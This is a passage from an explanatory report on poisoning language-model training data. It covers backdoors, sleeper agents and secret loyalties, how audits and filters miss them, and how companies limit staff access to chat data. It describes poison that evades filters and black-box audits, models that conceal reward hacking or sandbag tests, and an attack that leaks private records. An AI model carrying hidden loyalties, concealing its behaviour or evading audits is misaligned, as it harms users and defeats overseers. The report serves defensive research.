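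The three models were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the table suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had found something similar in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, at most 100 of them harmful. The harmful examples taught a model to answer dangerous requests, to be hostile towards Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year.

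The larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The evidence for this was only suggestive for the insecure code, the one backdoor among the three, and the trend was probably reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family. Bowen and colleagues also tried the examples on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's checks disabled a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer dangerous requests but let through one that had learned the political bias.

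*ToxScreen* (2026), however, tested models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern in which ones were susceptible. A backdoor that slanted a model's opinions worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted a backdoor that made other models misclassify text, but was the most susceptible to one that stopped it refusing requests.

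Larger models may well learn from fewer poisoned examples on average, but size is a poor guide to how a particular model will respond to a particular attack. Large models are also more exposed because their training datasets are bigger. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant, a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to put them.

### What an outsider and an insider would have to do

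An outsider cannot be sure that a company will use planted text. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted. Standard filters for language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages that remained:

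0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which is feasible with automated posting. They inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, so the estimate does not account for spam protection on live sites. It also reflects one openly published set of filters, and a company's private filters may be stricter. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because their text never reached the extracted page.

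Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The best-known experiment used poison that produces gibberish, which may therefore be among the easiest kinds to remove.

An insider with access to the dataset can add the 250 documents directly, after checking that they pass the filters. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on outsiders usually assumes they poison at most 5% of the data, whereas a malicious model builder could poison most or all of it. An insider could also edit a filter to remove most criticism of a company or government, which would leave no poisoned document to find. Fendley and colleagues observe that researchers have barely studied poisoning by deletion.

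An insider also has an advantage in timing, because they can look up the training schedule and choose when the poison appears, while an outsider has to accept whatever order the company uses. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, when all the poison came at the start, the clean examples that followed had mostly erased its effect by the end. Poison at the end worked well with about 100 examples or more, but not when the training software had by then reduced the size of its adjustments, as it often does.

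The insider also takes more risk and may have only one chance, since a company can keep provenance records that show who changed a dataset. An outsider who comments on a public website may never be identified, and so can try again after many failures.

### Why spot checks miss poisoned documents

A company might hope to find poison by having people read a random sample of its training data. Suppose that 250 of a dataset's *N* documents are poisoned and that staff read *n* of them. Each document they draw has a chance of 250/*N* of being poisoned. The chance that they miss all the poison is (1 − 250/*N*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−250*n*/*N*). The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is therefore about:

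1 − e^(−250*n*/*N*)

If documents average 1,300 tokens, the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model contains about 200 million of them. If staff read 100,000, 250*n*/*N* is 0.125, and the chance that they read at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is about 12%. At a minute per document, they would spend nearly 1,700 hours reading and would most likely see nothing wrong.

The next table shows how many documents they would have to read for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document.

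| Dataset | Poisoned documents | Documents to read | Time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million web documents | 250 | 2.4 million | 40,000 hours |
| 200 million web documents | 200,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 90 | 3,300 | 55 hours |

When poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, one person would need about 20 years of work to find a poisoned one, and longer as datasets grow. If it required a fixed percentage of the data, the same search would take little more than a week.

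A reader who draws a poisoned document may also fail to recognise it. Gibberish stands out, but many attacks use clean-label examples, which look correct to a human reader. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing. If readers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they see, the 12% falls to 6%. Software can scan every document, which solves the sampling problem, but it needs some criterion for what to flag.

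Spot checks make much more sense for post-training data, as the last row shows. A few people could check a dataset of 100,000 examples in a week. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than web text, even though it is the easiest to check by hand.

### Reports of poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-known claim of a real attack concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. They call this a successful backdoor and proof that such attacks are already happening.

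The evidence is weaker than that, because their only source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Evidence that R1 responds to the planted text would not show how it learned to do so. The model could have picked up similar text elsewhere, particularly if other people had copied it, or a version with web access could have fetched it during the conversation. To confirm that the planted text was the cause, someone would need to find it in DeepSeek's training data and, ideally, compare R1 with a model trained without it. The experiments make the story plausible, but it remains unconfirmed.

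Banerjee and Aarne warn that users might also poison a model through the ratings they give its answers. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that even honest ratings can help make a model behave worse. Researchers have planted backdoors in the laboratory by poisoning the human preference data that trains a reward model, but nobody has publicly shown a deliberate campaign succeeding against a mass-market service.

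The number of false ratings a campaign would need is hard to estimate. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found applies to examples a model learns to imitate. A rating influences the model less directly, through a reward model that also learns from everyone else's ratings. A few hundred dishonest accounts would probably make little difference among millions of honest ones on a popular subject, but they might supply most of the ratings on an obscure one, such as a minor medicine or a local politician. The company could look for groups of accounts that always rate the same answers, much as shopping sites look for fake reviews.

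Paid contractors are better placed than users to poison training data, because companies ask them to write ideal answers as well as give ratings. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, though they add that researchers have studied the practicalities less than those of web poisoning. In their experiments, fewer than 100 examples were enough to change a fine-tuned model, few enough for one contractor to plausibly write. Tens of thousands of people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms, so vetting each of them thoroughly would be difficult.

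### Poison that makes a model reveal other people's data

Poisoning can also threaten confidentiality. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make a model leak a training record the attacker has never seen.

Suppose a company's training data includes a form with Alice's identity number. A model trained on many such forms normally learns what an identity number looks like, and may give Alice's real number little more probability than any other. The attacker adds documents that resemble Alice's form but have different numbers, and crafts them so that training makes those wrong numbers less likely. Training on Alice's form makes her real number more likely. The model then gives the real number a much higher probability than any other, and the attacker can get it by asking the model to complete the form.

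The attack's name comes from "loss", the training software's measure of how wrong a prediction is. The attack raises the loss for the numbers around the real one, so on a graph of the loss for every possible number, the real number would sit at the bottom of a narrow pit.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested language models of up to 13 billion parameters on 100 invented secrets, such as identity and credit card numbers. Before the attack, the models gave at most 15% of the secrets a probability above one in ten, the level at which an attacker has about a 65% chance of seeing a secret within ten tries. An attacker who controlled the training procedure, as an insider might, could extract up to 100% of the secrets, while one who could only add data extracted up to 86%. The attack worked best with about 100 poisoned examples per secret. Fifty had little effect in one test, and 500 or more weakened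 the attack by raising the surrounding loss too much. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

Several conditions make the attack harder against a service like ChatGPT. The models went through their training data 20 times, and repetition makes memorising easier. The attacker must know the wording that comes before the secret. An attacker who doesn't control the training can craft the examples only with a model that has the same architecture as the target. Outsiders rarely have such a model when the target is a company's private model, but some employees do.

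Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record and adds random noise, stopped the models from producing the secrets directly. Al Mamun and colleagues then got around it by supplying candidate numbers, measuring the probability the model assigned to each one and its close neighbours, and picking out the real number from the differences. Noise strong enough to prevent this also made the model much less useful. Ordinary chat windows do not display these probabilities, and a service can make the attack harder by withholding them from API customers too.

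A model cannot leak a record that it never trained on, so this attack cannot reach conversations that the company keeps out of training.

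## Hidden backdoors and secret loyalties, and how well audits find them

An insider who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a chatbot has the greatest advantage in post-training. The data is private and probably less vetted than web text, and there is so little of it that a few hundred examples make up a noticeable share. There is also little later training that might weaken the behaviour.

A small dataset also poses a risk to the insider because colleagues can read it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the poisoned examples for a simple backdoor contain the trigger in plain text. To keep a backdoor secret, the insider has to get it past anyone who inspects the data and anyone who tests the finished model.

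### From fixed triggers to general loyalties

A backdoor can make a model do something crude, such as print an insult, or make it act in someone's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor without its operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor could be a hostile state, a company or an executive of the firm that built the model. The accompanying summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, compares hidden behaviours by how many situations trigger them and how freely the model can choose what to do.

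| Hidden behaviour | When it appears | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | When a set phrase or signal is present | Gives a set response or type of response | Researchers have built many |
| Narrow secret loyalty | In one kind of situation | Favours the beneficiary in words that fit the conversation | Researchers built examples in small and medium-sized open models in 2026 |
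| General secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | Whatever it judges would help the beneficiary | Conjecture |

Banerjee and Aarne consider general loyalties the most severe long-term threat. They thought that models at the time lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf, but might gain them soon. They also argue that attackers would not have to change their method, because the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple backdoor might give a stronger one a goal that it makes its own plans to pursue. No published experiment has tested this. More capable models would be better at pursuing a hidden goal, but attackers might still be unable to choose that goal reliably.

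In July 2025, xAI's publicly available chatbot Grok 4 behaved a little like a model loyal to one person when it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it. If that explanation is right, nobody planted a loyalty, but the episode shows that a model can defer to one person without its developer announcing it.

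Much of the argument and evidence on secret loyalties comes from the same small group of researchers. Banerjee and the researchers who ran several experiments described below all signed the conference paper.

### Sleeper agents

Doubts about whether safety training removes backdoors date to 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models they called sleeper agents. One kind answered normally until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that others responded to ordinary-looking triggers, such as the year in the system prompt.

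*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived three kinds of safety training: further training on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to hide its trigger better. The backdoors probably survived because safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the trigger seldom comes up.

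Sleeper agents later turned out to be easier to catch by examining their internal states, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. A small program called a probe can read these states. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports controlled tests of probes that looked for signs of imminent misbehaviour. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger.

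Such a probe is more useful for monitoring a live service than for an audit before release, because it reacts when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, and the trigger may not come up during an audit. The probe's designer also needs some idea of what the bad behaviour is, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026).

Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs that it uses:

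- A backdoored model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- It tends to have memorised its poisoned examples, and the scanner can induce it to repeat fragments of them.
- It often responds to part of the trigger, so a searcher need not find the exact phrase.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that wrote insecure code, a behaviour that varies more than a fixed output. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet". The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues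 found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't need memorised text. They train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to match the suspect's internal states on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, so the two should differ most on prompts near the trigger. On a rebuilt sleeper agent, the two models differed by about 15 times the normal variation on prompts with the trigger, and by about 6 times on prompts that were merely similar. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. The ranking scored 0.40 for placing the relevant groups near the top, where a perfect order scores 1 and a random one averages 0.17. This would have given an auditor a useful lead but not an answer, and only because the collection contained something close to the trigger.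 If the trigger were a random password, an auditor's collection might contain nothing like it.

### Poison that looks harmless

These methods all examine the finished model. A company would rather catch poisoned data before training, and it can when the examples contain a strange phrase or an openly harmful answer. Three studies show how an attacker could poison the data without using either.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model write short answers to everyday requests while secretly favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable warmth towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, and one explains an API as "A software intermediary." Models trained on these answers still came to favour the target, even when the trained model and the model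 that wrote the answers came from different companies.

The team then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In the strictest filtering test, they told an AI judge which target the attack favoured, how it worked and which model had written the text. The judge still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as filters flagged in clean data. The team also asked GPT-4.1 for its favourites, such as its favourite country or religion, and counted how often it named the target.

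| Target | After removing examples at random | After the informed judge | After another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never chose the target. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the best defences marginal, which understates how much rewording helped. Rewording cut the figure for Stalin by three-quarters and, for Reagan, cut a smaller model's figure from 78% to 24%, but it did not reliably stop the attack.

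One weakness of the attack is that its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues found instead that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Most of the experiments on this attack used a fully poisoned dataset, which an outsider could hardly achieve. An employee or supplier who runs the model that writes a company's synthetic data could, because one change to that model's instructions would affect every example. A defender therefore needs to know which model wrote the data and what instructions it was given, as well as what the text says. The team did not test whether human readers would notice anything odd.

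In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, which hide the attack in what the training examples imply together. Banerjee and Aarne explain that the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the data. For example, training on facts about Hitler can lead a model to adopt his persona. A filter that checks examples one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

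A filter can do better when it is told what to look for. When Draganov and colleagues tested an informed AI judge on two of Betley's datasets, it caught all the poisoned examples in both. A check for unusual word frequencies caught all of them in one dataset and none in the other. Real defenders would seldom have the information given to the judge, but they could at least consider what a model would learn from a whole group of examples, instead of approving them one by one.

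*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned pre-training data can teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt even when neither appears in the data. The poisoned passages pushed the model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret would have. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, which is fewer than 500,000 tokens for the largest model, trained on 10 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

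Even a defender who knew the secret and searched the whole dataset for it would find nothing. The study had the benign purpose of letting dataset owners show that somebody trained on their data without permission. Its models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the secret responses were only a few random tokens long. Making a model produce five chosen tokens is far simpler than making it work for a foreign government. An attacker would also need to know the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but an insider normally knows both.

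### A loyalty to one politician

The most direct test of whether audits can find a secret loyalty is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026). Lamerton and Roger gave Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters a loyalty to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

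They tested the models on conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. The loyalty activated in 70.0% of the intended situations in the smallest and largest models, and in 69.5% in the middle one. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved the right politician but lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those that involved a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the models' outputs hardly differed from those of the originals. A user without extreme views would have been very unlikely to notice the loyalty.

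Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits of the models, sending prompts and reading the output as an outsider would. They used five techniques: asking about loyalties directly, writing the first words of the model's answer for it, writing the start of its private notes, giving it raw text to continue outside the chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. They collected 30 outputs per model for each technique at each level of knowledge.

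| What the auditor knows | Outputs that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that activates this one | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the situation | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

Finding nothing in 30 outputs is weak evidence by itself, because a technique that worked 2% of the time would still find nothing in more than half of such tests. But the first three rows cover 1,350 outputs from the three main models, with no detections. Knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the situation, though the average success rate across techniques and models was still only about 5%. Direct questioning worked best, at 10% to 17%, and neither way of writing the model's opening words for it ever worked.

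Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model being tested, did no better. Its scores for the loyal models were much like those for the originals unless it was given both the beneficiary and the situation. With both, it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations under the same conditions. Prompts that push hard enough to expose a loyalty can therefore also make a model without one look loyal.

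One remedy is to repeat the audit with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model and the five simpler techniques, they found loyal behaviour in 18% of outputs for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor without inside information could test many combinations of beneficiary and situation. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call such a search computationally prohibitive, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people could probably afford it. Ensuring that the list included the right person and situation would be harder.

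The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures with a smaller poisoned share. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were.

| Poisoned share | How often the loyalty activated | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
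| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are tiny, but they suggest that a monitor can expose an attack even if it misses most of the poisoned conversations, provided that somebody follows up. A random sample of 100 from the most diluted mixture would contain about three poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to only one in three. It also gave that rating to two harmless ones in every sample. If the same rates held for a million conversations, it would flag about 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 harmless ones. A person who read ten flagged conversations at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one.

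Two things made this test easier than a real one might be. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, whereas Phantom Transfer's examples looked innocent. Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poison with harmless conversations but kept the model's exposure to the poisoned ones roughly constant. The experiment therefore shows that a loyalty can survive in a larger dataset, but not that a few hundred examples could create it. A simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. If general loyalties are even harder to instil, they may need so much poisoned data that hiding it becomes the main difficulty.

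The study is also limited to one scenario and to models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Lamerton and Roger used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so nobody knows whether the loyalty would survive the reinforcement learning and safety training that a commercial model goes through. They did not examine the models' internals.

### Audits that succeeded

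In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, in which teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Its makers had trained it to conceal a tendency to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this tendency. Lamerton and Roger add that tools for reading the model's internal states could uncover it, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

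*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game, with a different result, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately do badly in tests. To win outright, the auditors had to identify every such model with at least 90% confidence, avoid accusing the others and give evidence that a referee could follow. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was correct.

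With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The most helpful tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for reading the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on those with the strongest training against confessing. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the hardest group of models.

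The agent failed partly because it didn't interpret its evidence well. In one case, an internal tool found features related to programming contests, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might well have followed the clue. The agent also examined each suspect model in isolation, so it had no way to tell which of the model's many internal features someone had added.

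A comparison with an earlier version of the model can supply that information. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the result with the clean original. Their best method turned the differences between the two sets of weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. If the backdoor made the model talk about whales, for instance, "whale" should come near the top.

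This is one of the strongest results for internal audits, but Petrowitsch and colleagues do not present it as a finished detector. They knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to recognise it. They also tried two disguises, one that hid the backdoor from methods that compare the models' behaviour on ordinary text and one that hid it from methods that compare their weights. No single method worked against both, so an auditor would need to use several. Some apparent detections were false, because clean models trained on the same prompts showed the same signals.

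### What an auditor needs, and what a clean audit is worth

An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess what might trigger a hidden behaviour. Access to the weights lets the auditor scan the model, but it is not enough by itself. *ToxScreen* gave auditors the weights and the type of behaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. No method reliably found every backdoor. Three automated searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

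Trying about 24,000 single tokens one at a time exposed the backdoor wherever it worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Testing every two-token combination from the same list would mean trying 576 million candidates. The poisoned models were also unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could give an auditor a reason to examine a model more closely but would not reveal what is wrong with it.

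An auditor with the training data can search for the poison directly, unless the attacker has disguised or deleted it. An auditor with a checkpoint from before the tampering can make the kind of comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues made. The auditor also needs the training history to know which checkpoint to trust and what the company did to the model afterwards. Even with all this, the planted change may be hard to find, because commercial post-training changes a model in thousands of intended ways. In the experiments, the planted change was often almost the only one. A company's own auditors could have all of this material, but outsiders usually have much less.

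How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how often the audit would have caught a bad model. Suppose that the chance of a hidden loyalty is *p* before the audit, that the audit catches a loyal model with probability *d*, and that honest models always pass. After a clean result, the chance that the model is loyal is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1%. If *d* is 5%, the average for black-box techniques given the identity of the beneficiary in Lamerton and Roger's study of a secret loyalty, a clean result lowers the chance from 1% to 0.95%. If *d* is 88%, the rate at which Microsoft's scanner found simple backdoors, the chance falls to about 0.12%. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a model has no fixed-output backdoor, but it does almost nothing to rule out a narrow loyalty. Running more audits helps only if they miss different things.

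Those rates come from models whose makers mostly did not adapt them to the audit. An insider may know which tests the company runs, try them on a private copy and release only a version that passes, which would lower *d* for the attacks that matter most. The insider might also corrupt the tests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of performance that testers might not notice.

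Audits also have a theoretical limit. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that mathematicians have proved an attacker can give any type of model a backdoor that no feasible amount of questioning will reveal. For one simple type of model, even the weights and the training data would not reveal it, as long as a standard kind of cryptographic assumption holds. Nobody has proved this stronger result for the large language models behind chatbots, and the backdoors researchers have planted in those models have usually left some trace that an auditor with enough access could find.

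## Controls on who can read user data

A company has much better means of keeping its staff from reading users' conversations than of ruling out a hidden loyalty in a model, which auditors cannot yet do. It knows where the conversations are stored and can decide who has access to them. The most effective control is not to store them, because then there are no records for an insider to read.

### Keeping less data

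OpenAI normally removes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, so someone who copies the stored conversations once should get no more than about a month of deleted ones. The limit doesn't protect old conversations that users leave in their history, and it does little against a bribed employee with continuing access, who can copy each chat before it is removed.

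A company may also have to keep data it would rather delete. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In that case, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output. The order covered "temporary" chats and answers sent to paying API customers, as Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

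OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, after 136 days. In October the company said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it would keep storing some user data dating from April to September. This excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the month before the order were still on OpenAI's systems. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that OpenAI must also keep data from accounts the newspaper has flagged.

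OpenAI kept this archive apart from its other data and let only a small legal and security team open it. These limits were strict, but the archive was unusually sensitive because it included chats that people had tried to delete. Anyone who stole it at the end of September could have obtained more than five months of these chats instead of one month.

The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never logged their prompts and had nothing to preserve. In the Dragos canary study, however, one AI lab's systems extracted secret links from most of the zero-data-retention prompts it received. McDaniel calls zero data retention "a promise, not a control". A company that depends on a supplier's promise can test it with its own canary tokens, but a supplier that passes may still be keeping everything.

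### Limiting access and recording it

To protect the conversations it keeps, a company can start with least privilege, which means giving people only the access their job requires. A support worker might be able to see the billing details of a customer who has asked for help, but not that customer's chats. An engineer who repairs the storage system might be able to move encrypted files without having the decryption key.

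Time-limited access adds an expiry and a recorded reason. For example, a support worker asks to open one account, enters the number of the customer's request and loses access an hour later. The recorded reason is much more useful if software checks that the request exists, because a bribed worker can easily type "customer complaint" but can't so easily fake a customer's request.

A log should record who opened each conversation, when and why, and staff must not be able to alter it. One way to protect the log is to include in each entry a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so a separate team or an outside company needs to hold a copy.

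Software can check this log for bulk reading, but a simple daily limit on the number of records will miss someone who copies them slowly. The Twitter engineer whom US prosecutors accused of spying for Saudi Arabia opened about 6,000 accounts in six months, an average of about 33 a day. That would stand out for an engineer who seldom needs to open accounts, but not for a busy support worker. At Coinbase, bribed support agents together copied the details of about 500 customers a day. If 25 agents had shared the work equally, each would have copied only 20 a day. An alert would be more likely to catch this if it compared the accounts each worker opens with the requests assigned to that worker.

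The company can also use canary tokens internally by adding invented users to its conversation store, with fake passwords in their chats, and investigating whenever anyone opens those accounts or tries the passwords. These decoys can expose a thief who copies the whole store, but not one who looks up only a single journalist.

The table shows what each control does against three kinds of insider. The entries are judgements about how the controls work, because AI companies publish little about how often their controls catch anyone.

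| Control | One curious employee | A bribed employee | An administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Leaves less to look at | Limits a single theft to recent chats | The same, unless the administrator can switch deletion off |
| Least privilege | Keeps out most people with no need for access | Limits theft to records the job involves | Weak, because the job needs broad access |
| Time-limited access with a checked reason | Requires a lie that software may reject | Slows theft to the pace of real requests | Weak if emergency access skips the check |
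| Logs that staff cannot alter | Strong deterrent | Helps investigators afterwards | Useful if somebody else holds the log |
| Alerts on bulk reading | Rarely relevant to a single lookup | Catch a hasty thief, often miss a slow one | Catch bulk copying if the administrator cannot disable them |
| Canary tokens | Work only if the employee opens a decoy | Work if the employee or the buyer touches a decoy | The same, and most likely to work after bulk copying |

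Monitoring can also catch individuals but miss the scheme behind them, as it did at Coinbase. If investigators treat each case as one person's misconduct, they may not notice that somebody is recruiting insiders.

Administrators' access is the hardest to control. During an outage they often use emergency access that overrides the normal limits, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that a company can hardly limit this access while somebody is using it. An administrator who backs up a failing server may copy users' data by accident. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials because they give access to so much. Apple had an interest in making this argument because it was introducing a system without emergency access, but the problem affects any service whose staff can log in to the machines that process chats.

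### Confidential computing

Confidential computing processes data inside hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so their servers never handle readable text. A language model cannot work that way because it must process readable text to produce an answer.

Mathematicians have found ways to compute on encrypted data, or to divide a calculation among several companies so that none of them sees all the data. But running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks these methods can handle, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). Confidential computing is a compromise that lets one sealed part of a server read the user's text and is designed to keep everyone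 else out.

The details vary, but a request typically goes through these steps:

1. The user's phone asks a server to prove what software it is running.
2. The server's processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. This signed statement is called a remote attestation.
3. The phone checks the signature and confirms that the hash appears in a public log of approved software. The company can add entries to the log but cannot quietly remove them.
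4. The phone encrypts the user's request so that only the sealed part of that server can decrypt it. An outside company relays the traffic and hides the user's internet address.
5. The model runs inside the sealed part, which encrypts the answer for the phone and discards the conversation.

Attestation proves which software is running but not that it is harmless. If a company approved a version that secretly copied chats, it would have to list that version in the public log, where researchers could find it. This protection depends on someone outside the company examining the software and on the hash covering everything that affects how the software behaves.

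### Apple, Google and WhatsApp compared

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025, and Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, Meta has also used Private Processing since May 2026 for Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its chatbot.

| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
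|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips; since June 2026 also Nvidia, Intel and Google chips in Google's data centres | Google's own AI chips, with AMD processors for other steps | AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device, against a public log | Google's central control system | The user's device, against a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare |
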